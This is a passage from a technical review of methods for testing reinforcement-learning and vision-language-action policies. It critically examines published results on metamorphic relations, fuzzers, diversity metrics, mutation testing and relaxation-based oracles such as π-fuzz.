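Comparing the paths a policy takes falls between comparing single actions and comparing outcomes. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues compared paths for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "pick the apple" and output a robot's movements. Their relations follow two patterns: trajectory consistency, where a change to the test should leave the robot's path the same, and trajectory variation, where a change should alter the path in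 a predictable way.

| Change to the test | Pattern | Required distance between the two paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace "pick" with "grab" | Consistency | At most δ |
| Add an irrelevant object | Consistency | At most δ |
| Change the brightness slightly | Consistency | At most δ |
| Replace "pick" with "don't pick" | Variation | At least δ |
| Move the target object by Δp | Variation | Between α‖Δp‖ and β‖Δp‖ |

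The distance between the paths is the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and both can change speed but not turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish. Timing doesn't affect it, but a single 15-centimetre detour gives a distance of about 15 centimetres, even if the robot corrects it at once. Two equally good ways around an obstacle can also be far apart. Comparing paths therefore doesn't solve the problems of corrected deviations and equally good actions.

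The experiment covered five models, two simulated robots and four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it into a container. Valle and colleagues began with 1,864 tests that the robots had passed and applied all five relations to each, which gave 9,320 follow-up tests. They also ran an ordinary success check on every follow-up test, such as checking whether the robot had lifted the object.

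| Threshold δ | Violations (share of follow-up tests) | Failed the success check too | Violated a relation only | Failed the success check only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 m | 7,182 (77%) | 3,655 | 3,527 | 640 |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 (48%) | 2,519 | 1,991 | 1,776 |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 (25%) | 1,418 | 882 | 2,877 |

These violation rates are weak evidence of how faulty the models are. Valle and colleagues set the thresholds at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. If the later distances were similar, about 80%, 50% and 20% would exceed the thresholds however good or bad the models were. The actual rates match these figures only roughly, partly because the variation relations don't treat a large distance as a violation in the same way. But the match is close enough to suggest that the thresholds largely determined the rates.

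Differences between the relations are more informative. At the loosest threshold, adding an irrelevant object produced the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. This result may partly reflect the test's design. The relation assumes that the new object is far from the target, but the experiment placed it only ten centimetres away. At that distance, a robot may have good reason to move its gripper around the object.

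The study gives no false-alarm rate and describes violations as potential faults. Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half of them violations of a relation, but they were asked to explain why the robot had failed, not to judge whether it had. They still identified problems that the success check had missed, such as collisions, jerky movements and needlessly long paths. Some of the 1,991 tests that failed only by violating a relation at the middle threshold must therefore reveal real faults, but it is unclear how many.

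The five relations worked for all the models, robots and tasks without being rewritten, which saved work. However, someone still had to choose the distance for the added object and the bounds α and β, and tune the thresholds, which some other methods fit to data. The experiments also used the task-specific success check to select the source tests, although the paper presents the relations as usable without any other oracle. Without that check, a tester wouldn't know whether a robot that repeats its path is repeating a success or a failure.

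### Choosing among existing relations

Running every relation on every source test takes time. The robot experiment needed about 61 hours of computing. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) reduced the number of runs by learning which relation to try on which test. A contextual bandit is a simple form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly chooses one of several options based on a description of the current case, called the context. It receives a reward only for the option it chose. Here, the context describes the source test, the options are the relations, and the reward is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The bandit sometimes chooses at random to learn about relations it has rarely tried.

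Spieker and Gotlieb tested this method on image models rather than policies. Their relations for an image classifier require the label to stay the same after a change such as blurring, flipping or rotating the image. There were 59 variants of these changes, so trying all of them on 10,000 images would have taken 590,000 runs, compared with 10,000 for the bandit. The classifier's accuracy was 96.6% on the original images, 72.9% after randomly chosen changes and 54.0% after changes chosen by the bandit.

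The bandit's learning and selection also take time, so each image took 0.1 seconds with the bandit and 0.06 with random choice. The bandit lowered accuracy 1.8 times as much as random choice but took 1.7 times as long, so it had almost no advantage per second. The bandit could be more useful for robots, because a single run took 7.5 to 35 seconds. If a bandit had chosen one relation per source test in the robot experiment, each source test would have needed two runs instead of six, and the total time would have fallen from 61 hours to about 20. This assumes that a bandit could choose as well for policies as it did for images.

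Using a bandit to select relations wouldn't reduce the design work. Spieker and Gotlieb distinguish identifying relations from selecting among them, and their method only selects. A person, or in some newer work a language model, still has to propose the relations. Someone also has to decide how to represent a test as input to the bandit, which takes domain knowledge. For images, Spieker and Gotlieb could use an existing network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. A tester of highway policies would need a comparable representation of traffic.

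A bandit can even make a bad relation more harmful, because it is rewarded for violations whether or not they reveal faults. Turning images upside down made the classifier mislabel 51% of all images and 92% of horse images. The bandit learned to favour this change, although Spieker and Gotlieb point out that upside-down images are unlikely in the data. If a tester gave the bandit "more rain, lower speed" along with several sound relations, it would probably learn to apply the rain relation wherever a correct policy has to speed up in the rain.

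## What hand-designed tests leave uncovered

A test finds a fault only if its operators can produce an input that triggers the fault and its oracle or metamorphic relation flags what the policy does there. In symbols,

failures found ⊆ R ∩ F ∩ D

where R is the set of inputs that the operators can reach from the available seeds, F is the set of inputs that trigger a fault, and D is the set on which the oracle or relation would raise a flag. A bigger budget lets the tester try more of R, but it adds nothing to R or D.

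### Rare inputs and unreachable ones

In BipedalWalker, an input lists 15 pieces of ground, each one of four types, so the operator can build at most 4¹⁵ courses, or about 1.07 billion. Kang and colleagues' random testing ran about 445,000 episodes in twelve hours. At that speed, one server would need more than three years to try every course. The tester still wouldn't know whether the robot can walk on ice, because none of the 15 values changes the friction of the ground.

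A merely rare fault is much less of a problem. If one course in 100,000 triggers it, the chance of missing it in 445,000 random tests is

(1 − 0.00001)^445,000 ≈ 0.01

For a fault that only ice triggers, the chance of missing it is 1, however many tests the server runs.

Making tests repeatable can also shrink R. In LunarLander, Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the simulator's random events, so the landscape is the same in every test and only the two components of the starting force vary. They ran the policy with four million evenly spaced starting forces and mapped the failures, which made up about 0.5% of runs. The map is a nearly complete record of where the policy fails on this landscape, but it contains no information about any other.

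### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a relation compares the policy's steering angles on two inputs x and y, for which the correct angles are c(x) and c(y). If the policy makes the same error e on both, the difference is

P(x) − P(y) = (c(x) + e) − (c(y) + e) = c(x) − c(y)

and the error disappears from the comparison. If the correct angle is the same in sunshine and in rain, a network that steers five degrees too far left in both passes even with a tolerance of zero. DeepTest could catch this error, but only because its inequality uses a human label for the right angle.

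A relation between outcomes, such as the highway relation about removing a car, can't flag an agent that already crashes in the source test.

### Six ways of searching the same inputs

Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers in MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA. One was MDPFuzz, in the updated version from Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication. Of the other four, CureFuzz searches for unfamiliar situations, SeqDivFuzz stops episodes early if they resemble previous ones, QDFuzz searches for varied behaviour, and G-Model generates inputs with a learned model. They repeated each twelve-hour run five times and counted a crash only if a second policy succeeded on the same input.

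The table gives the average number of unique crashes per run and, for CARLA, the standard deviation as a percentage of that average.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 (± 5%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 (± 55%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 (± 68%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 (± 9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 (± 42%) |
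| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 (± 67%) |

MDPFuzz has the highest average in every environment, but its lead over random testing in MountainCar is only 2%. In CARLA, its lead of 134 crashes is less than two standard errors, so five runs are too few to confirm it. The clearest result is in BipedalWalker, where MDPFuzz found 49% more crashes.

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed. Speed can explain why it beat the slower fuzzers, but not why it beat random testing, which ran more tests in all three tasks. In BipedalWalker, 3.3% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a unique crash, compared with 1.8% for random testing. QDFuzz had the highest rate, at 5.6%, but it ran fewer than a third as many tests as random testing.

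Some fuzzers wouldn't have benefited from more time. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so readily that they ran out of inputs to mutate within four hours in MountainCar and eight in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in each BipedalWalker run, so it may have dropped each seed after one crash.

A crash in this study is "unique" if its starting input or trajectory differs from those of the other crashes. If moving a car by a few centimetres leads to the same collision, that collision counts as another unique crash, so the 11,945 crashes could come from a handful of faults.

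### Counting kinds of crash

Kang and colleagues used a metric from *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) to estimate how many kinds of crash each method found. The metric compresses the data about each crash into a few numbers, groups similar crashes into clusters, and takes the number of clusters as the diversity score. The score is called input diversity when it is computed from the starting inputs and output diversity when it is computed from the trajectories.

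The number of clusters depends on the silhouette score. For each crash, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

over all crashes, so it is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart. The metric adds clusters only if this raises the score by at least 20%. If two clusters score 0.60, for example, three would need 0.72. If two clusters already score above 0.83, no larger number can qualify, because the maximum is 1. Suppose a robot's forward and backward falls form two very distinct groups. Three different causes of forward falls would then count as one kind of crash.

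| Method | BipedalWalker, input | BipedalWalker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In MountainCar, all six output scores are 2.0 and no input score is above 2.8. Across the three tasks, 20 of the 36 scores are exactly 2.0 and none is lower, so 2.0 is very probably the metric's minimum. In scikit-learn's widely used *silhouette_score*, the score is defined only for two or more clusters, so a search for the best number of clusters has to start at two. Bartlett and colleagues do report scores of 1, but for a humanoid robot in which they typically found only one or two failures, too few to compute a silhouette score. For a large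 set of crashes, a diversity score of 2.0 therefore means that the metric detected no finer grouping, which isn't evidence of exactly two kinds of crash.

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but has the lowest possible output score, well below random testing. In BipedalWalker, the difference between random testing and QDFuzz is within the variation between runs. The 8.0 for SeqDivFuzz is input diversity, as the table and a later passage make clear, although the paper calls it output diversity at one point.

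A search that finds more failures doesn't necessarily find more kinds of failure. In a parking task, Bartlett and colleagues compared a search for likely failures with one that also rewarded diversity. The diversity search found fewer failures (a median of 10, compared with 14.5) but more kinds (7, compared with 5).

A person also decides which data go into the clusters. For the humanoid robot, Bartlett and colleagues used only its vertical movement, which could be the same whether it fell forwards or backwards. Kang and colleagues checked the clusters by looking at four BipedalWalker crashes, and found that the two from one cluster were forward falls and the two from another were backward falls. This is encouraging, but four examples are too few to show how well the clusters match different faults in general.

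### Do different fuzzers find different faults?

The six methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting inputs, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. But in a space this large, low overlap is expected even between two runs of the same method. If 1.8% of the 1.07 billion BipedalWalker courses make the robot fall, there are about 19 million such courses. Two independent runs of random testing that each found 8,026 of them would have only about three in common.

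Better evidence comes from a retraining experiment in which Kang and colleagues trained the BipedalWalker policy further on the crashes from one fuzzer, then tested it again with all six methods. Training on the QDFuzz crashes reduced the number QDFuzz found by 42% but raised the number MDPFuzz found by 31%, from 8,952 to 11,702. Training on the CureFuzz crashes raised the number random testing found by 48%. A policy can therefore appear safer when tested with the fuzzer that supplied its training data, even though other methods find more crashes than before.

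The pattern doesn't always hold. Training on the SeqDivFuzz crashes reduced the crash count for all six methods. QDFuzz also found 2,418 crashes before the retraining, a third of its average in the main comparison, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

Even if the methods find different faults, combining them wouldn't extend R. All six kept the starting velocity in MountainCar fixed, so together they would miss the same velocity-related faults that each misses alone.

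### Does the novelty score help?

In their replication of MDPFuzz, Mazouni and Gotlieb isolate one part of the guidance, the novelty score. They first ran a corrected version of the original code with and without the score, under the same time limit. The version without the score found more faults in three of the four original tasks, all except CARLA.

They then rewrote the fuzzer and ran each version for 5,000 tests. This time, the version without the score found 33% more faults in CARLA and 175% more in the aircraft collision task. The time spent computing the score can't explain the difference, since both versions ran the same number of tests. Computing the score did more than double the total running time in every task except CARLA.

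Poorly chosen settings don't seem to be the reason either. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three novelty thresholds and 20 combinations of the score's other two settings, and none made the score worthwhile. They suspect that Pang and colleagues, who originally found the score helpful, compared MDPFuzz with a simpler version that still computed the score but didn't use it. That would have removed the simpler version's speed advantage, but it wouldn't explain why that version found fewer faults per test.

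The rest of the guidance did help. With equal numbers of tests, both versions of the fuzzer found more faults than random testing in six of the seven tasks. They tied with random testing on LunarLander, where failures are concentrated in certain regions and mutating promising seeds should have helped. Mazouni and Gotlieb see the tie as a sign that exploring by mutation has limits.

### Quality-diversity search

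Quality-diversity search tries to find failures of many kinds. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to policies. For every input x, the search records a quality f(x) and a behaviour descriptor b(x), a few numbers that describe how the policy acted. For each possible behaviour b, the aim is to find

x*(b) = arg min f(x) among all x with b(x) = b

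Here f is the total reward, and the search minimises it because the tester wants to see the policy do badly.

One algorithm for this, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid, here 50 by 50 cells. It mutates an input from the grid, runs the policy on the new input and finds which cell the behaviour belongs to. It keeps the new input if the cell is empty or if the policy earned less reward than it did on the input already there. Novelty Search, the study's other algorithm, ignores reward and looks only for unfamiliar behaviour.

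The descriptor determines which failures count as different. Suppose a tester of the highway agent chooses average speed and the number of lane changes as the descriptor. In one test the agent hits a fast car in the left lane, and in another it hits a slow car in the right lane. If both tests have the same average speed and number of lane changes, the crashes belong in the same cell, and MAP-Elites keeps only the one with the lower reward. Adding the lane of the collision to the descriptor would preserve both.

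Mazouni and colleagues used these hand-designed descriptors, two of them from earlier work:

| Task | Behaviour descriptor |
| --- | --- |
| LunarLander | Horizontal position and vertical speed when the spacecraft first touches the ground |
| BipedalWalker | Distance to the goal and angle of the body, averaged over the episode |
| Taxi, a grid-world game | Number of actions to pick up the passenger and then to drop them off |

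With 5,000 tests per run, MAP-Elites found more faults than random testing in all three tasks. The gain was up to 12% in Taxi, 30% in BipedalWalker and up to 206% in LunarLander. The LunarLander failures also filled 189% more cells of the grid, but the other two tasks showed no clear gain in faulty behaviours.

Counting cells favours a method designed to fill them, so Mazouni and colleagues also measured how varied the final states of the failed episodes were. By this measure, the LunarLander failures from the quality-diversity searches were up to 30% less varied than those from random testing. This is probably because the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape. These count as different failures because the descriptor excludes everything after the first contact.

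The study compared four pairs of descriptors for BipedalWalker. MAP-Elites beat random testing with all four, by 11.5% to 30%. Novelty Search found from about 20% fewer faults than random testing to 90% more, depending on the pair. MAP-Elites can therefore outperform random testing even with a mediocre choice of descriptors, at least among those that someone has already designed to be meaningful. Mazouni and colleagues leave learned descriptors to future work.

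### The operators stayed the same

These experiments mostly compare guidance, meaning the rules for choosing which inputs to mutate and which to keep. Kang and colleagues fixed the variables for each task, and the replication removed the novelty score without changing the operator. Mazouni and colleagues took their BipedalWalker operator from MDPFuzz. Better guidance can find more of the faults that the existing operators can reach, sometimes many more, but these experiments don't measure how many additional faults a better operator could reach.

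Guidance was at least part of the problem in LunarLander, so the tie there isn't clear evidence against the operator, which makes small random changes to the force. In the quality-diversity study, MDPFuzz again only matched random testing, while MAP-Elites found up to three times as many faults, apparently with the same operator. The repair of the BipedalWalker operator doesn't test operator design either, because it only stopped the operator from returning unchanged inputs and so added nothing to R.

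A direct test would keep the fuzzer the same and change the operator. In MountainCar, for example, a tester could vary the starting velocity and count the valid crashes that occur only at velocities other than the fixed one. Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether a tester would gain more from a new search algorithm or from mutating one more variable.

### Planted faults as a measure of test strength

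Counts of failures don't show how many faults a test missed. Mutation testing partly does, because the tester knows where the planted faults are. Its operators change the policy's training, not the test inputs. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 operators from 48 types of real fault, but left seven out of their tool, μPRL, because those seven need custom code for each task and so aren't generally applicable. For example, an operator that makes rewards rarer has to fit the way a particular environment computes its rewards.

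To check whether a test set kills a mutant, Thomas and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each with one normal agent and one mutant. They ran both agents in each pair on the tests and used Fisher's exact test to determine whether the mutant failed significantly more often (p < 0.05). If the normal agent fails 5 of 50 tests and the mutant fails 12, p is about 0.11, so the mutant survives. The mutation score is the average share of pairs in which the tests killed the mutant.

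A useful set of mutants should give strong tests a higher score than weak ones. For the weak tests, Thomas and colleagues generated 200 random starts and kept the 50 in which the normal agent stayed furthest from failure. They needed a different definition of "far from failure" for each task. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the definition combines the cart's position with the pole's angle. For the strong tests, they trained a network to predict failures and used it to select 100 difficult starts.

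They also tested RLMutation, the tool Tambon and colleagues presented in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*. The abbreviations in the table are names of training algorithms.

| Task | μPRL, weak tests | μPRL, strong tests | RLMutation, weak tests | RLMutation, strong tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole (DQN) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CartPole (PPO) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
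| LunarLander (DQN) | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| LunarLander (PPO) | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Parking (SAC) | 0.20 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Parking (TQC) | 0.03 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Humanoid (SAC) | 0.00 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Humanoid (TQC) | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |

Thomas and colleagues summarise the gap between strong and weak tests as sensitivity, which is (strong − weak) / strong, where each term is a mutation score. For μPRL, average sensitivity was between 0.50 and 1.00 outside CartPole. For RLMutation, it was never above 0.04, because its mutants were so easy to detect that even the weak tests killed most of them. Each tool used its own rule for deciding when a mutant was killed, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Still, the weak tests for LunarLander with PPO scored 0.08 with μPRL and 0.83 with RLMutation, so a mutation score means little unless we know who designed the mutants.

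The difference in test set size may exaggerate the sensitivity of μPRL. The strong set had twice as many tests, which makes a significant result more likely even if the tests are no harder. The failure rates in the earlier example, 10% and 24%, give p ≈ 0.11 with 50 tests per agent but p ≈ 0.01 with 100.

Sensitivity can also be high when detection is poor. For the humanoid robot trained with SAC, sensitivity was a perfect 1.00 because the weak tests killed nothing. The strong tests killed the mutant in only 17% of pairs, even after Thomas and colleagues had excluded the mutants they considered undetectable.

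Thomas and colleagues discard a mutant if it performs about as well as the normal agent on the normal agent's training configurations. This exclusion can hide the gaps that R leaves. Suppose a highway agent trains only on dry roads, and a mutant is worse only in the rain. The procedure would discard this mutant as harmless, so a test set without rain would not score lower for missing it.

One of the 15 operators, which Thomas and colleagues did not implement, makes every training episode start from the same state. The resulting agent would probably perform worst from other starting states, so it would be a good check on whether a test varies its starting states widely enough.

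## Relations built by making a task easier

The highway relation about removing a car holds because decisions that succeed in heavier traffic still succeed with one fewer car. Eniser and colleagues turned this argument into a general testing method, with a definition of "easier" that doesn't depend on the task. Their tool, π-fuzz, needs the policy, a simulator that it can start from any state, and operations that make a state slightly easier or harder.

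### What "easier" means

A random seed r fixes all the chance events in a run. A state t relaxes a state s if

for every policy π_s there is a policy π_t such that, for every seed r, if π_s succeeds from s under r, then π_t succeeds from t under r

On the highway, s has one more car than t, and π_t makes the same driving decisions as π_s. A single π_t has to work for all seeds, so it can't use advance information about which cars will enter the road.

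As before, p(π, s) is the probability that π fails from s. Let p*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves from s. The central proposition is that if t relaxes s and p(π, s) < p(π, t), then π has a fault at t. To prove it, take the best policy for s. By the definition, some policy for t succeeds under every seed for which that policy succeeds from s, so p*(t) ≤ p*(s). Therefore

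p(π, t) > p(π, s) ≥ p*(s) ≥ p*(t)

and some other policy fails less often than π from t. The tester only has to compare two failure rates of the policy under test and never needs to know p*.

Eniser and colleagues call a state with such a fault a bug. A seed-bug is a single run in which π fails under seed r although another policy would have succeeded with the same state and seed. If t relaxes s, and π succeeds from s but fails from t under r, the run from t is a seed-bug, because the definition of relaxation guarantees that some policy succeeds from t under r.

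Two runs are enough to establish a seed-bug, but a seed-bug may not be a bug, since the decision that failed under r may have had the best chance of success overall. Testing with a single seed can also miss a bug: if a policy needlessly fails from t 30% of the time, it will pass 70% of such tests. Seed-bugs and bugs are the same only when nothing in the simulator is random.

### Random actions as mutations

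MDPFuzz needs a handwritten operator to mutate a starting state. π-fuzz instead lets the agent act for a few steps and uses the state where it ends up:

1. Put a random initial state from the simulator into a pool.
2. With probability 0.8, pick a state from the pool. Otherwise, get a new initial state from the simulator.
3. Take a random number of steps from there, up to a limit of 3 on the highway and 25 in LunarLander and BipedalWalker.
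4. Add the resulting state to the pool if its Euclidean distance from every state already there exceeds a threshold.
5. When time runs out, apply an oracle to every state in the pool.

For example, if two highway states differ by 3 in one variable and by 2 in another, their distance is √13 ≈ 3.61, which just exceeds the highway threshold of 3.6.

π-fuzz chooses actions uniformly at random in about 80% of the walks. In the rest, it samples them from the policy's output probabilities, which helps in games where random actions soon lead to hopeless states. (Judging by the explanation and the results, the published pseudocode swaps these two cases.) In LunarLander, sampling some actions from the policy raised the average number of seed-bugs from 22.5 to 59.1.

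The distance filter takes time and rejects near-duplicates. Without it, π-fuzz found 336 seed-bugs in LunarLander, but the average distance between them fell from 1.8 to 1.1. The filter affected the count much less in the other two games.

Any state that the agent reaches by acting can occur in the simulator, so nobody has to write ranges or rules against overlapping cars. Failure may still be unavoidable from that state, but the oracles are designed not to count this against the policy. But the walks can vary only what the agent's actions can change or what differs between the simulator's initial states. If every initial state has a dry road, steering can't make it icy. A person also has to set the walk length and distance threshold for each game, and the operation that adds or removes a car is a handwritten mutation operator.

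### Harder and easier neighbours

π-fuzz has three oracles, which all use the proposition but compare different states.

| Oracle | When it applies | Comparison | What it reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug oracle | Always | Up to 500 harder states | The state, if the policy fails less often from a harder one |
| Seed-bug oracle | The policy fails from the state under r | Up to 500 harder states | The run, if the policy succeeds from a harder state under r |
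| Extended seed-bug oracle | The policy succeeds from the state under r | 500 easier states | Every failed run from an easier state under r |

The bug oracle estimates each failure rate from 50 runs, so testing a single state can take 501 × 50 = 25,050 episodes, while the seed-bug oracle needs at most 501.

Changes that make a state harder also have to be small, because a policy that fails from a state will rarely succeed from a much harder one. Suppose a policy crashes from a state but would survive 5% of the versions with one extra car and 0.1% of the versions with five. With 500 attempts, the seed-bug oracle would almost certainly expose the fault if each attempt added one car, but would have only a 39% chance if each added five. π-fuzz therefore applies one operation per comparison and never chains operations.

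Eniser and colleagues ran each experiment eight times, with a limit of 24 hours per run. On the highway, the bug oracle reported 553 bugs on average, compared with 589 for an exact oracle. The seed-bug oracle reported 71, compared with 80. The bug counts are much higher than the seed-bug counts because the policy happened to succeed from most of the faulty states under the one seed that π-fuzz tried.

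For comparison, they tested a step-level relation, under which a policy that succeeds from a harder state should take the same first action in the easier one. It identified only 40 of the highway seed-bugs, and it also raised false alarms.

The seed-bug oracle found 59 seed-bugs in LunarLander and 13 in BipedalWalker. In LunarLander, 98% of them also passed the comparison of failure rates, so a seed-bug there is usually a good sign of a bug. The extended oracle found many more in all three games, but it can report up to 500 altered versions of one state, so its totals are a poor measure of the number of separate faults.

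### Differences that arise by chance

The proposition is about exact failure probabilities, but the bug oracle uses estimates and flags the tested state if any harder state shows a lower failure rate. Suppose an optimal policy fails 10% of the time from some state and from every harder version of it. In 50 runs from each state, it will fail about five times, but the count will vary. Over 500 comparisons, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one harder version shows fewer failures than the tested state, which would make the oracle report a bug in an optimal policy.

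This can happen only where some of the risk is unavoidable. It seems to have been rare in LunarLander, where the bug oracle reported only slightly more bugs than the seed-bug oracle. For the highway, Eniser and colleagues use the proposition to infer that the exact oracle would confirm every reported bug, but that doesn't follow when the rates are estimates. The totals of 553 and 589 are compatible with some false alarms among the 553.

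More runs and a significance test would help. Suppose a policy fails 24 times in 200 runs from a state and 10 times in 200 runs from a harder one. The rates are 12% and 5%, and the pooled rate is 34/400 = 8.5%, so

z = (0.12 − 0.05) / √(0.085 × 0.915 × 2/200) ≈ 2.5

If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur in about 0.6% of comparisons. That is convincing for a single comparison, but 500 comparisons would produce about three such results by chance.

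To keep the chance of any false alarm across 500 comparisons below 5%, the tester would need a z threshold of about 3.7. Reaching it with failure rates of 12% and 5% takes about 440 runs per state instead of 200. Repeating only the suspicious comparisons with new seeds would take fewer runs. Eniser and colleagues leave confidence bounds to future work.

### When removing an obstacle makes the task harder

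Eniser and colleagues say that designing their relaxations takes manual work for each task but "hardly any domain knowledge". Relaxations require less knowledge than a relation such as "slow down by 25% in the rain", which specifies how the right behaviour changes. But someone still has to know that the changed task is easier, and more runs can't correct a mistake about that.

Suppose a lander has to choose between a firm plain and one covered in dust too soft to hold it, and its sensors can't tell them apart. A rover parked on the firm plain is an obstacle, but it also shows where the ground is solid, so a good policy lands beside it and always succeeds.

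Once the tester removes the rover, the layouts with firm ground on the left and on the right look the same to the policy. A policy that always takes its most likely action will land on the same side in both and fail in one. π-fuzz would report that failure as avoidable because another policy would have landed on the other side. But that policy would fail in the other layout, so π-fuzz would report an avoidable failure for every policy with these sensors. The definition of a relaxation avoids this problem only by assuming that the policy sees the full state, including the type of ground.

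Removing an obstacle can make a task harder if the agent is using it for support. In BipedalWalker, the relaxation makes the ground smoother, and the random walks can leave the robot in mid-stride. If its front foot is resting on a bump and the operation removes that bump, the foot is left in the air and the robot may fall whatever it does next. Smoothing only the ground ahead of the robot would prevent this, but the designer has to anticipate the problem.

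Enişer (2025) argues in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* that in all three games the decisions that avoid a crash from the original state also avoid one from the relaxed state. This is clearly true in the highway game. In LunarLander, the relaxation lowers the surface, so repeating the same engine commands would bring the spacecraft almost to rest where the ground used to be and then let it drop. The lower surface is probably still a relaxation, but only because a good policy could use the extra time to fire the engine again.

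Eniser and colleagues think a tool could also automatically generate relaxations that add fuel or extend deadlines. A later deadline is safe because the agent can ignore the extra time. Extra fuel is safe only if the simulator doesn't model its weight, since a heavier spacecraft is harder to slow down.

The operation is therefore easy to write, but justifying it takes knowledge of the task's physics and the policy's sensors. Elsewhere in the thesis, Enişer says more cautiously that such relaxations are easy to find "in some special cases". In their review, Mazouni and colleagues classify the relaxation functions as context-dependent inputs to π-fuzz. They also point out that π-fuzz only handles failures visible in a single state, which includes a collision but not waiting at a green light for a minute.

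### Relaxations computed from a planning model

A program can find the relaxations automatically if someone supplies a formal model of the task. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) does this for classical planning. The model is deterministic and lists all the variables and their possible values, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action.

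Let c(π, s) be the cost of the policy's plan from s, which is infinite if the policy never reaches the goal, and let h*(s) be the cost of the lowest-cost plan from s. A state s is a bug if c(π, s) > h*(s), as in the earlier testing framework of *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022). Bugs therefore include states from which the policy reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary, as well as solvable states from which it never reaches the goal.

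The method builds on simulation relations. A state t simulates s if every action available in s has a counterpart in t, and the counterpart leads to a state that simulates the one reached from s. Whatever the agent can do from s, it can then also do from t. Eisenhut and colleagues use a more general version called a dominance function, which also measures how much easier t is:

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

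If D(s, t) = 3, the cheapest plan from t costs at least 3 less than the cheapest plan from s. If D(s, t) = −2, it may cost more, but by no more than 2. The oracle flags t if

c(π, s) − c(π, t) < D(s, t)

Suppose the policy's plan costs 10 from s and 15 from t, and D(s, t) = −2. The cheapest plan from s costs at most 10, so the cheapest plan from t costs at most 12, and the policy's plan from t costs at least 3 more than necessary. The relaxations in π-fuzz couldn't reveal this, because they only allow a comparison when t is known to be at least as easy as s.

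The program computes D once per task by splitting the variables into groups, refining a dominance function for each group until it stops changing, and adding the results. Eisenhut and colleagues then use D in two kinds of oracle. A state-morphing oracle changes one variable of the test state at a time and compares the policy's plans from up to ten of the resulting states. A bound-maintenance oracle stores the lowest known cost u(s) for every state it has seen and uses the inequality h*(t) ≤ u(s) − D(s, t) to improve the bounds for other states. It can therefore use one good plan to show that an earlier plan was wasteful, without another run.

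They tested policies represented by ASNets, networks that learn one policy for a family of planning tasks. The table gives the percentage of test states that each oracle flagged in six of the nine families. The search oracle searches directly for a better plan, and the combined oracle shares its results with the bound-maintenance oracle.

| Task family | State-morphing | Bounds, no search | Search | Combined |
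| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| MBlocks | 0.7 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

In these families, neither oracle that only compares policy runs finds as many bugs as search, and adding search to the bounds improves on search alone by at most 3.6 percentage points. The main advantage of the bound-maintenance oracles is speed. In Transport and two other families, the search-based oracles that overtook them needed more than half an hour to do so. ASNets are slow, so each extra policy run takes a long time. This hurts state-morphing, which Eisenhut and colleagues expect to do better with faster policies.

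This depends on the formal model, because the program derives D from the conditions and effects of the actions. A simulator such as CARLA returns only the next state, so the program would have no conditions or effects to analyse. Eisenhut and colleagues also leave random events to future work, so their method does not cover the traffic in the highway game.

Where a model exists, the program avoids the mistakes a person might make with rovers and bumps. If an obstacle supports the robot, the model has to describe that support, and a correctly computed D will not classify removing the obstacle as harmless. But the guarantee covers only what the model contains, so if the model leaves out the weight of fuel, the program will wrongly certify extra fuel as a relaxation.

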